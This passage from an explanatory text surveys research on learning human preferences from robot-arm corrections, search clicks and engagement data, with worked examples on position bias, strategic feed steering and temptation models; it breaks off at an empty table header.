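Suppose a person wants the robot to carry a cup lower and presses down on the arm. In the bent path, "closeness to the table" rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The person also pulls the arm slightly towards their body, so "closeness to the person" rises from 0.3 to 0.4. With α = 1, the first weight goes up by 0.3 and the second by 0.1.

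This rule follows from the noisy-rational formula, with some shortcuts. The formula scores the bent path by its reward, less a penalty for the effort of pushing. The denominator covers every path the person could have asked for, which takes too long to compute while someone is holding the arm, so Losey and colleagues approximate it using the planned path alone. The weights then affect the logarithm of a push's probability only through the reward of the bent path minus the reward of the planned path. This difference equals the weights multiplied by the change in features. If the robot's initial belief about the weights is a bell curve around their starting values, the most probable weights are the starting values plus α times the sum of all the feature changes. α is the variance of that bell curve, so the more uncertain the starting weights are, the further the pushes move them.

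Because the robot learns weights and not just a new path, one push can affect the rest of the task. If someone pushes the arm away from one obstacle, the robot also stays farther from the next one.

Ten people tried the method on a seven-jointed arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They needed less force and less time to correct the arm than when it used impedance control. They rated the robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7 on average, compared with 1.7 under impedance control, but did not find it more predictable. The researchers chose the objective themselves and showed participants the desired path.

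### Pushes that change more than the person meant

In each of those tasks only one weight was wrong, so the robot had no other feature it could wrongly attribute a push to. With several features, accidental changes like the pull towards the body in the cup example become a problem. Losey and colleagues therefore tested a more cautious rule that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most.

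Twelve people compared the two rules. When the cup was both too high and tilted, the one-feature rule ended with more accurate weights. When only the height was wrong, the one-feature rule did better on the tilt, which had been right from the start, but worse on the height. In both tasks it produced fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo things the robot had wrongly learned. It did not significantly reduce the time or force they used.

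A push that undoes an earlier mistake fits the model, because the mistake made the robot's plan worse and the push improves it. The model fails when a person temporarily makes the plan worse so that a later push can make it better.

### Two pushes that form one plan

Losey and colleagues start by assuming that the person chooses each push as if the robot will behave perfectly from then on, and so has no reason to plan a second push. The method then multiplies the probabilities of the pushes together, which is correct only if each push depends on the person's reward function and the robot's current plan, and not on the other pushes.

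Suppose two robot arms are carrying a bag of groceries to the wrong side of a table, and a person can push only one arm at a time. The first push moves one arm towards the correct side but squeezes the bag, which changes progress by +1 and shape by −1. The second push moves the other arm the same way and restores the bag's shape, which changes both by +1.

The learner considers two reward functions, both with a weight of 1 on progress. The weight on shape is 0 under "shape does not matter" and 2 under "shape matters". The table shows the probability of the pushes under each reward function, with β = 1.

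| What the learner considers | If shape does not matter | If shape matters |
|---|---|---|
| First push, or doing nothing | 73% | 27% |
| Second push, or doing nothing | 73% | 95% |
| Both pushes, as separate choices | 53% | 26% |
| Both pushes, as one plan | 47% | 87% |

When the learner treats the pushes as separate choices, it favours "shape does not matter" by about 2 to 1, although the person took care to restore the bag. The first push counts against "shape matters" by a factor of 2.7. The second push counts in favour of "shape matters" by a factor of only 1.3, because that push is a good move under either reward function.

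The last row treats the pushes as one plan with a total effect of +2 on progress and 0 on shape. The alternatives are doing nothing and repeating the first kind of push, which would end at +2 on progress and −2 on shape. Someone who did not care about shape would be just as happy with the repeated push, so restoring the bag favours "shape matters" by about 1.85 to 1. All of this evidence depends on including the repeated push in the choice set, because the plan is worth 2 more than doing nothing under both reward functions. If doing nothing were the only alternative, choosing the plan would give no evidence about shape.

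The rule that moves the weights by the change in features would also miss the preference. If we ignore any replanning between the pushes, the first push changes shape by −1 and the second by +1, so the weight on shape ends where it started.

### Nine people and a bag of groceries

*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) tested this situation with two real robot arms and a nearly full bag. The robot was heading for the wrong container and did not know that it should avoid squeezing or stretching the bag. Nine participants each corrected it in five episodes, pushing one arm at a time. The researchers told the participants what to aim for and gave the robot three candidate reward functions.

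When the robot interpreted each push separately, it identified the right candidate 31% of the time, no better than guessing. When it ignored the individual pushes and compared the final path with the original one, it was right 53% of the time. Interpreting the pushes as a sequence raised this to 82%.

More pushes did not fix the problem with interpreting each push separately. The right candidate sometimes started with a high probability but was no longer the most probable after further corrections, so more data made the learner more wrong, as it did with the myopic choices about the rug.

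To score a sequence of pushes, Li and colleagues add up the rewards of the paths that result from each push, giving earlier paths less weight, and subtract the total effort. They then compare this score with the best score possible with the same number of pushes under the same reward function. If every useful first push squeezes the bag, the best sequence includes a squeeze too, so the squeeze is no longer strong evidence that shape does not matter. Finding the best sequence is slow because it requires searching over both when and how to push, so the researchers do it in advance for each candidate reward function. This is easiest when there are few candidates.

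The final path was a poor guide because participants could not correct both arms at once. Some parts of it kept the right distance from obstacles and others kept the bag in shape, but it did not do both throughout. A robot that relies on the final path also cannot learn anything until the task is over.

Nine people is a small sample, and accuracy varied widely among them. The task also put the separate interpretation at a particular disadvantage, because no single push could move the bag the right way without deforming it. Li and colleagues also ran an online simulation in which 15 people steered simple robots with the arrow keys. With one robot, the final path was about as informative as the full sequence, because people could correct the robot almost perfectly. With two robots, the final path was much less informative than the sequence. The sequence method was more accurate than the separate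 interpretation in both cases, so assuming independence can reduce accuracy even with one robot.

### Pushes about something the robot cannot represent

All of these methods assume that what the person wants is among the reward functions the robot can consider. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes someone who pushes a robot's arm away from their body when the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also brings the arm closer to the table, which the robot has a feature for, so the robot learns to stay near the table. The weight-moving rule changes a known feature's weight after any push that changes that feature, even if the person meant to correct something else.

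*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a remedy in which the robot estimates β for each push instead of fixing it in advance. A low β means that none of the reward functions the robot can represent explains the push well. β and the scale of the rewards enter the formula only as a product, so the researchers keep the overall size of the weights fixed to make values of β comparable.

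For pushes, they estimate β from wasted effort. The robot works out the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, then computes:

β = k ÷ (2λ × (actual force² − gentlest force²))

Here k is the number of joints and λ sets how much people mind effort. On a seven-jointed arm with λ = 1, if a push of size 1 would have been enough, a push of size 1.1 gives a β of about 17 and a push of size 3 gives 0.44. Someone who presses straight down to lower the arm wastes little effort, but someone who lowers it by accident while pushing it sideways, away from their body, uses far more force than lowering it required.

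The robot then converts β into a probability that the push was about something it can represent. To calibrate this step, the researchers recorded single pushes from 12 people whom they had told what to correct. The robot changes the weights by the full amount if the probability is 1 and leaves them unchanged if it is 0.

Another 12 people tested the method on a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. In half the tasks, the robot lacked the feature that participants were trying to correct. In these tasks, estimating β instead of keeping it fixed significantly reduced regret, measured here as the difference between the features of the robot's actual path and those of the desired path. When the robot had the relevant feature, the extra caution from estimating β made no significant difference.

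Participants also reported less unintended learning. They did not rate the robot as better at understanding or completing the task. This is unsurprising, because a robot that ignores a push it cannot explain does not learn what the person wanted.

### What β cannot distinguish

The method can fail when a known feature is correlated with the missing one. Bobu and colleagues showed this with demonstrations rather than pushes. Twelve people guided a robot arm to keep a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had features only for efficiency, the table and a laptop. Some of the paths also stayed well away from the laptop, and from one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. When a path kept clear of the body but not the laptop, the robot correctly had low confidence. Pushes should cause the same mistake when a push away from the body is also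 an efficient way to move the arm away from the laptop.

The robot can also have low confidence when it has the right feature. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The robot measured closeness by adding up the distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path by that measure went straight down and stayed low. A single human demonstration looked like a poor attempt by the same measure, and the robot could not clearly identify the goal until it had combined all 12 demonstrations.

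Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a missing feature from a wrong human model. The robot needs a richer reward function in the first case and a different model of how people push in the second. Learning less is a sensible precaution in both cases, and the researchers suggest that the robot could also stop and ask for clarification.

A high β also does not guarantee that the robot has interpreted a push correctly. The first push in the grocery example may well be the gentlest push that produces that combination of progress and squeezing. If so, it would pass the test for wasted effort, and the robot could confidently learn that the bag's shape does not matter.

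One response to missing features is to learn without a fixed list of them. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Mehta and Losey (2022) train a neural network to score the path the person chose above slightly altered versions of it. This method still assumes that a correction is an improvement, and it may make misunderstandings harder to detect. Bobu and colleagues warn that a very flexible set of reward functions will often contain one that explains any single input, so the robot needs many varied inputs to discover that no single function explains them all.

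Extra corrections help only if they distinguish between the possible explanations. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, placed a cup next to a laptop in a task where the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. They trained four models on paths that moved the arm away from the laptop. All four learned to avoid the area where the two objects had been, and none learned that the laptop was the reason.

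The researchers then kept the robot's motion fixed and moved only the laptop. That left the laptop as the only possible explanation for the edit, and one of the models learned roughly the right preference. Ngui and colleagues produced all the examples themselves, so their study doesn't show whether other people would make equally informative edits.

### When people step in

The methods described so far learn from how a person changes the robot's path. The timing of a correction can also be informative, because the person chose to let the robot continue until then. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analyse 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and put down objects. The data come from an experiment that Shuangge Wang and colleagues published in 2025.

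The analysis turns each correction into pairwise comparisons. Some treat the corrected path as better than the plan it replaced, either as a whole or moment by moment. Others use only what happened before the correction and assume that the robot's behaviour seemed to get steadily worse until the person intervened, so each moment counts as better than the next. A neural network learns a score for the robot's behaviour from one kind of comparison at a time.

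The first test was whether these scores could identify where the person wanted the object to go. In preliminary runs, comparing whole paths gave an error of 0.70 (0 is perfect), comparing them moment by moment gave 0.07, and using only the behaviour before the correction gave 0.16. So the robot could learn a lot about the goal without seeing what the person did after stepping in. Treating a correction as a single comparison between two whole paths, which is close to what the weight-moving rule does, discarded much of the available information.

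The second test was predicting how soon a person would intervene. The timing comparisons did best, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds in the preliminary runs, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds for the comparisons between paths. On most measures, the scores worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald trained the network on tasks with known goals and have not yet used the scores to control a robot, so the study does not show that using the scores would reduce the number of corrections people need to make.

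Learning from timing also requires a model of the human. The researchers tried another assumption, that the robot's behaviour seems to improve up to a peak and then gets worse, but it was less accurate in both tests. Neither version allows for someone who notices a problem late or is not paying attention. Citing the 2025 experiment, Wang and Fitzgerald point out that people's decisions to intervene do not always match whether the robot is succeeding or failing. A robot that treats every moment without a push as acceptable may therefore learn to repeat mistakes that the person did not notice.

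## Clicks: assuming the user saw the options and was not steering the feed

Just as a person may not notice a robot's mistake, a user who doesn't click on an item may never have seen it.

Treating a click as a preference means assuming that the user saw the alternatives, chose the one they liked best, and did not think about how the click would change later recommendations. But people look mostly at the top of a list, and some click to train the system.

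### The examination model

Search engineers deal with unseen options by splitting the probability of a click in two:

chance of a click = chance that the user sees the item × chance that the user wants it, having seen it

This examination model assumes that the chance a user sees an item depends only on its position, and that the chance the user wants it depends only on the item and the user.

Suppose article A is at the top of a page, where 90% of users see it, and 20% of those who see it want it. Article B is further down, where only 30% of users see it, but 50% of those who see it want it. The click rates are 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% for A and 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% for B. A system that ranks by clicks puts A first, although users who see B are two and a half times as likely to want it. More page views would not correct the ranking, because the click rates would stay the same. The system would keep A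 at the top, where it would continue to get more clicks.

Inverse weighting corrects the order by dividing each click by the chance that the user saw the item. In 1,000 page views, A gets 180 clicks that count for 1.11 each, a total of 200. B gets 150 clicks that count for 3.33 each, a total of 500. Dividing by 1,000 gives 0.2 and 0.5, the true chances that people want each article. The weights make up for the unseen displays on average, so the system does not have to work out which of the users who ignored B had seen it.

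The method needs every position to have some chance of being seen. It also gives large weights to clicks in positions that few users see. If only 1% of users see an item, each click on it counts as 100, so one accidental click can distort the ranking. Engineers often cap the weights, which brings back some of the bias but makes the results less erratic.

### Eye-tracking and swapped results

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) tracked students' eye movements while they used Google to answer ten questions. The 29 students with usable recordings looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked the first far more often.

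The first result may simply have been better, so in a second phase the researchers swapped the top two results for some students, reversed the whole page for others and left Google's order alone for the rest. None of the students suspected any manipulation. Judges separately ranked the results by how promising they looked.

In 27 searches with Google's own order, a student clicked exactly one of the top two results and the judges preferred one of them. Students clicked the first result in 19 of the 20 cases where the judges preferred it, but clicked the second in only 2 of the 7 cases where the judges preferred that one. On the swapped pages, students clicked the second result in 7 of the 17 cases where the judges preferred it. These are small numbers from a handful of students, but they suggest that people trust a search engine's order even when they have looked at both results. The examination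 model doesn't account for such trust, because in it position affects only what people see.

On the reversed pages, students clicked on results that the judges considered less relevant. A click therefore indicates that a result looked better than the others the student saw, not necessarily that it was good. Joachims and colleagues proposed using clicks only for comparisons. If someone skips the first result and clicks the second, the system infers that they prefer the second. In the first phase, these inferences matched the judges' assessments 81% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 90% of the time. But such comparisons always favour a lower result over a higher one, so a system that learns from them tends to reverse the existing ranking.

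*Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* (Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel, 2016) used inverse weighting instead. To estimate how often people see each position, the researchers spent a week swapping the top result on a search engine for scientific articles with one at a random position among the first 21. If an article gets clicks from 18% of users at the top and 6% in fifth place, the model implies that people see fifth place a third as often as the top. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the order.

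In simulations, a system trained on unweighted clicks hardly improved with more data, whereas the weighted system approached the performance of one trained on complete relevance judgments. The researchers then compared the two on the live search engine by mixing their results in a single list and recording which system's results users clicked. The weighted system won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

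The simulations also showed that overestimating small chances that people see an item did little harm, but underestimating them could make the ranking worse. In the example with two articles, if the designer assumes people see B's position with probability 0.6 when the true value is 0.3, B's estimate is 0.25, still ahead of A. If the designer assumes 0.1, B's estimate is 1.5, which is impossible for a probability, and even an unpopular article in that position could overtake A.

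### Estimating position effects without random order

On a platform for short-term jobs, users were about 10 percentage points less likely to save the sixteenth recommendation as a favourite than the first. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) cautions that position may not explain the whole difference, because the platform did not order the jobs at random and may have put better ones first.

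In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection*, D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues (2026) asked 204 Americans to pick one of ten news articles on each of four political topics. They randomized the order of the articles and, separately, the numbers of likes and shares displayed beside them, so better articles were no more likely to appear at the top or to show more likes. The top article received 17.8% of clicks and the bottom one 7.8%. The article with the most likes received 21%, and the one with the fewest 7.2%.

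D'Ignazi and colleagues analysed these choices with the noisy-rational formula, adding terms for position and likes to each article's score. The score then predicts clicks better, but it no longer measures what readers want from an article. On a real platform, popular articles tend to have more likes and higher positions. A learner that left out those terms would attribute clicks caused by placement and like counts to the content of the articles.

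Showing people lists in random order makes the lists worse, so many companies try to infer position effects from ordinary click records. A common method uses two neural networks, one that scores the item and one that scores its position, and adds the scores to predict clicks. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows when this can work. Suppose B has only ever appeared in its lower position. Its click rate of 0.15 could mean that it has a 0.3 chance of being seen and a 0.5 chance of being wanted. It could equally mean that the chances are 0.9 and 0.17, in which case A is the better article. More clicks cannot show which explanation is right, just as more choices cannot separate β from the gap between two rewards. The system has to observe the same item, or at least similar items, in different positions.

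Hager and colleagues also help to explain why models trained on clicks from a good ranking system can turn out worse than models trained on clicks from a poor one. They prove that the system that produced the clicks makes no difference if the click model is correct and its data has enough variety. If the click model is wrong, the old system's ranking can magnify the error. For example, the old system may have used information that the new model lacks. Items at the top then get more clicks than the features available to the new model can explain, and the model may attribute the extra clicks to position. In simulations, reweighting the data to even out where items appeared reduced the magnification but not the original error.

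### When position affects more than what people see

The examination model can also fail because position changes what people do after they have seen an item. Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026), in *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, tested this on recordings of 87 people choosing films from a page like those of streaming services. The page had ten rows of films that scrolled sideways, and the rows were in random order. If the model were right, people who had looked at a film would be equally likely to click on it in any row. In the second column, they clicked on 3.9% of the films they looked at in the first row and 1.3% in the sixth. Click rates also differed significantly between rows in the third column, but not in the other three columns tested.

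Kang and colleagues conclude that the examination model fails on these data. Every participant saw the same 30 screens, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than you would expect from the number of recordings. Part of the gap may come from which genres happened to be in the first row.

Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, argues that a preference for the top of the page can be rational. In Ma's model, users know that the list runs roughly from most to least relevant and that looking at each further item takes effort. They stop when the best item so far is good enough compared with what they expect from the rest. On this account, the students who trusted Google's order behaved sensibly, since the first result usually is better. Their clicks reflect their beliefs about the search engine as well as their view of the result.

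A user who stops after one item may have found what they wanted, or may have been so disappointed that they expected nothing better below. How far down the list the user went is not enough to distinguish these cases. Improving the ranking also makes learning harder, because users stop sooner and leave less evidence about the lower items.

Ma used the depth of each search as evidence about all the items the user passed. On records from the Chinese search engine Baidu, this gave rankings closer to experts' judgments than those from comparable models trained on clicks. Ma notes that a 2024 study of the same records found no consistent benefit from the standard corrections for position. Inverse weighting therefore works when the examination model is roughly accurate, as it seems to have been on the scientific search engine, but a designer cannot rely on it elsewhere.

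### Clicking to train the feed

Correcting for position still leaves the assumption that users click on any item they see and want. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) contrasts two kinds of user. A naive user does whatever is most enjoyable now. A strategic user also considers the enjoyment from future recommendations, based on how they think the algorithm will respond.

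Suppose a cat video is worth 1 to a user and skipping it is worth 0. The user believes watching it will bring ten more cat videos worth 0.2 each, while skipping it will bring ten varied videos worth 0.5 each. Watching is then worth 1 + 2 = 3 in total, and skipping is worth 5. With β = 1, the user skips the video 88% of the time. A learner that assumes the user is thinking only about this video infers it is worth −2.

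The researchers tested for strategic behaviour with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The player chose the songs at random throughout, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what people believed about the algorithm.

The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest received no such information.

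Participants who believed that likes mattered most liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who believed that listening time mattered most. Expecting personal recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and spend less time on each song. They seem to have sacrificed some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more information.

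Participants may have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Cen and colleagues reply that the prospect of recommendations also increased clicks on controls that the instructions never mentioned, such as pause and restart. This is a good reply for the effect of recommendations, but a weaker one for the effect of information about likes, which was much the same among people who expected no recommendations and so had no feed of their own to improve. Those people may have been cooperating with the study or following habits from other platforms.

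The extra likes were also not necessarily misleading. The experiment did not measure how much people enjoyed each song, so it cannot show how far a learner would misjudge their tastes. In the survey that followed, however, one participant described giving a thumbs-up to a song they hated because they wanted more punk music. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed, for fear of getting too many like them, or opened links in a private window to keep them out of their profile. About 47% of participants described steering their own feeds, 28% did not, and the other answers were unclear. These figures are rough because the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers, and its classifications varied considerably between runs.

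### Looking further ahead than the learner assumes

A recommender that takes clicks at face value assumes that users are completely myopic, so that they never click or skip an item to steer their future feeds. When a user does look ahead, the recommender attributes the future benefit or cost to the item on the screen. It therefore overestimates how much the user likes the punk song and underestimates how much they like the cat video. Inverse weighting does not correct these errors, because the user saw both items.

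Myopia pushes the learner's estimates predictably away from delayed benefits. The direction of the error from steering depends on what each user believes about the algorithm. A user who thinks the feed responds to viewing time may cut the cat video short, while one with the same tastes who thinks it responds to likes may watch to the end without liking it. Users may also behave differently when the platform changes its algorithm, even if their tastes stay the same. Cen and colleagues point out that a platform might test a new algorithm, see more likes and conclude that users prefer it, when they actually like its suggestions less and are trying to correct it.

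Steering the feed can also make users' preferences clearer. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes a model by Haupt and colleagues in which users choose their first few items strategically, and this lets the system tell their preferences apart. Similarly, people who were teaching in the coloured-tile game gave a learner better evidence than people who were just playing.

A designer might therefore want the recommender to assume that users are steering. The recommender would then need a model of what the user thinks a click does in order to interpret the skipped cat video correctly. It would also misinterpret the choices of everyone who is not steering. Someone who skipped the video because they dislike cats would get more cat videos.

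## Clicks and viewing time: assuming that what people consume is what they value

A recommender could learn the wrong preferences even if it knew exactly which items a user had seen and the user wasn't trying to steer the feed, because people often watch things they would rather not watch. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away.

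Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a platform that only wants its users to be happy, setting aside the common explanation that feeds are unsatisfying because platforms earn money from attention. This platform can still make its users worse off, because it judges their happiness by how long they stay.

### Two systems sharing one session

In their model, a user goes through a stream of items one at a time. An impulsive "system 1" reacts only to the current item. If the item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one automatically. If it does not, a deliberate "system 2" decides whether to stay, taking into account what is likely to follow. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones, so they correspond to reflective preferences. The model has four parameters:

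- b is the average benefit of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is what the user could have gained by doing something else in the same time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which the researchers call moreishness.

A session starts with a phase in which system 2 is interested. It lasts 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth b − W. Then system 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This second phase lasts p ÷ (1 − p) items on average. Each of those items costs the user W and brings no benefit. Adding the phases together gives:

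average value of a session = (b − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

average length of a session = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

If the average value would be negative, system 2 does not open the app at all.

If b = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.75, System 2 wants four items on average, worth 8 in total. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Average items consumed | Average value to the user |
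|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.75 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.875 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0, because the user stays away |

A platform that measured only session length would see it nearly triple and then suddenly drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net value. In this example, that level is p = 8/9, with sessions of 12 items.

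Moreish content can also be better. Suppose b rises with p, from 3 at p = 0 to 3.5 at p = 0.5. The average session is then worth 9 instead of 8, so the user gains from the extra engagement. If b keeps rising at the same rate, the average session's value falls to 7.2 at p = 0.8, although sessions are twice as long as at p = 0.

Engagement can also mislead a platform when users face no temptation. A long series of instructional videos may keep people watching when one short video would have told them what they needed. In the model, the series has a higher q but a lower b than the short video. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for users than the best available content, it is either more moreish than the best content or has a higher q and a lower b. If no content is very moreish and all items are worth about the same, maximizing engagement gives users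 nearly as much value as they could get.

### What session lengths leave out

Swapping p and q does not change the formula for session length. The user consumes five items on average both when q = 0.75 and p = 0.5 and when q = 0.5 and p = 0.75, but gets a value of 7 in the first case and only 1 in the second. The full distribution of session lengths is also identical, so the platform could not tell the two cases apart by recording more sessions.

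Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could survey users about how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. Their model predicts that as sessions get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if p is higher than q and eventually rises if q is higher. The platform could also ask how long people had wanted to stay, since any time they stay beyond that depends only on p. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but even a small survey could help a platform decide how much to rely on engagement.

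The model assumes that all items are drawn at random from the same pool and that users correctly estimate what a visit is worth. It shows how engagement and value can diverge but does not estimate how often they do.

### Menus that contain a temptation

In the model of temptation that Milli studied, which the economists Gul and Pesendorfer published in 2001, people choose twice. They first choose a menu, and later choose an item from it. Each item has a value u, which is how much the person would want it on reflection, and a value v, which is how tempting it is. Faced with the menu, the person picks the item with the highest u + v. The menu as a whole is worth:

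value of a menu = highest u + v on the menu − highest v on the menu

Suppose item A is a documentary with u = 5 and v = 0, and item B is a gossip video with u = 1 and v = 6.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu | Item the person picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 5 | 0 | 5 | A |
| B only | 7 | 6 | 1 | B |
| A and B | 7 | 6 | 1 | B |

Suppose a person picks B when A and B are both available, but would rather be offered only A. This preference contradicts a learner's assumption of rational choice, because someone who always picks the best option cannot be worse off for having another one.

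Temptation can make a person worse off even when they resist it. If B's temptation is 3 instead of 6, its total is 4 and the person picks A. The menu with both items is then worth 5 − 3 = 2, compared with 5 for A alone. The difference is the effort of resisting B. A platform that recorded only consumption would record the same choice of A from either menu, so its data would not show that adding B had made the person worse off.

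The person's choices from a menu depend only on the sum of u and v. If A had u = 1 and v = 4, and B had u = 5 and v = 2, the sums would still be 5 and 7 and the person would still pick B, but B would now also be what they wanted on reflection. Milli proves that, for any record of consumption, the sums can be divided in a way that fits the record and exactly reverses the person's reflective ranking of the items. A learner therefore cannot recover these preferences from consumption alone, even with unlimited data and the right model of temptation.

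### Learning from comparisons of menus

Milli shows that comparing menus provides the missing information. In the original example, the person prefers a menu with only A to one with both options, and is indifferent between both and only B. This reveals that B is more tempting and that they would give in to it. When the temptation is weaker, they rank A alone first, both second and B alone last, which reveals that B is more tempting but that they would resist it. If they want B on reflection, as in the case with the reversed ranking, they rank B alone first.

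Twenty items can form more than a million menus. But a menu's value depends on only two of its items, the one with the highest u + v and the one with the highest v, so n items give at most n(n + 1) ÷ 2 different values to sort, or 210 for 20 items. Milli's algorithm recovers the full ranking of menus using a number of comparisons proportional to n² log n. If a small fraction of pairs of menus can be in the wrong order, a number proportional to n log n is enough.

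These mathematical results assume that people answer every question without error and foresee how they will behave when tempted. Platforms also rarely ask people to compare menus, but someone who blocks an app on their own phone has made such a comparison by choosing a menu without that app.

### Paying for fewer options

For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded their phone time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases users could not override it immediately.

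Although nobody paid them to, 78% of the participants who were given a feature for limiting their app use set limits that restricted it, and kept them into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, this group spent 22 minutes a day less on the apps than people without the feature, a 16% reduction. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to have the feature for three weeks. This is strong evidence for the pattern in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, in which people value having fewer options.

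In a separate treatment, the researchers paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Between three and six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group, which suggests that using the apps is partly a habit. Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that people would use the apps 48 fewer minutes a day, a 31% reduction, if they had no self-control problems. This is more than the 22-minute reduction from the limits alone because, in the model, using an app less today also weakens the habit.

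The 31% figure depends on assumptions about how demand responds to prices and how quickly habits fade. The surveys also guided participants through setting limits that matched their own ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature without this guidance would have had less effect. People in experiments may also accept such restrictions to please the researchers. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept limits in place for 12 weeks, and that those who used limits more also showed more signs of self-control problems on other measures. The first point is especially persuasive, since people are unlikely to restrict their use of Instagram for three months just to be polite.

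Individuals differ widely from these averages. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later policy brief, estimates that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A recommender that discounted everyone's viewing time by a third would therefore be wrong about many users. People who overuse the apps may still be better off with them. The brief puts the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, while estimates of the benefit to users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year for a single platform. The experiment took place before short videos became so popular, which may have changed the size of the problem.

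### What users say about an engagement-based feed

Self-control problems affect how much people consume, and may also affect which items a platform shows if it ranks items by the behaviour it expects from users. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues examined this on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They showed each user both sets in random order and asked whether the user wanted to see tweets like each one.

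Across all tweets, users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings normally vary). But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The algorithm's selection also contained more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24).

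Twitter's own experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with the chronological feed. The algorithm therefore increased use, even though users said they liked its ranking of political tweets less. The small positive result for tweets overall suggests that engagement is still a useful signal and that the problem is larger for some kinds of content than for others.

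Some types of engagement seem to be worse evidence of what people value than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected feeds from 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in the autumn of 2024. They used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with each user's stated values. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm promoted among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own.

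Likes and reposts matched users' stated values fairly well, but replies had almost no relation to them, and the correlation was slightly negative for Democrats. People may reply to a post because they object to it. Yet X's published code weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that when users argue with posts they dislike, the algorithm shows them more such posts. They have not tested this causal claim, and their analysis of individual engagement covers only 149 people. The mismatch was much smaller for Republicans, and disappeared for them in a second study.

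### Recommending what people would ideally read

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built and tested an alternative. They asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used these answers to train one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones. New participants reacted to 42 of the articles, then received a recommendation for one of the other ten.

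The main comparison covers 2,504 people for whom the two models recommended different articles. For example, the model of ideal preferences was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the model of actual preferences was more likely to recommend a story about a celebrity paternity scandal. Everyone then read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen to. The ratings below are all on seven-point scales.

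| Outcome | Recommendation based on actual preferences | Recommendation based on ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
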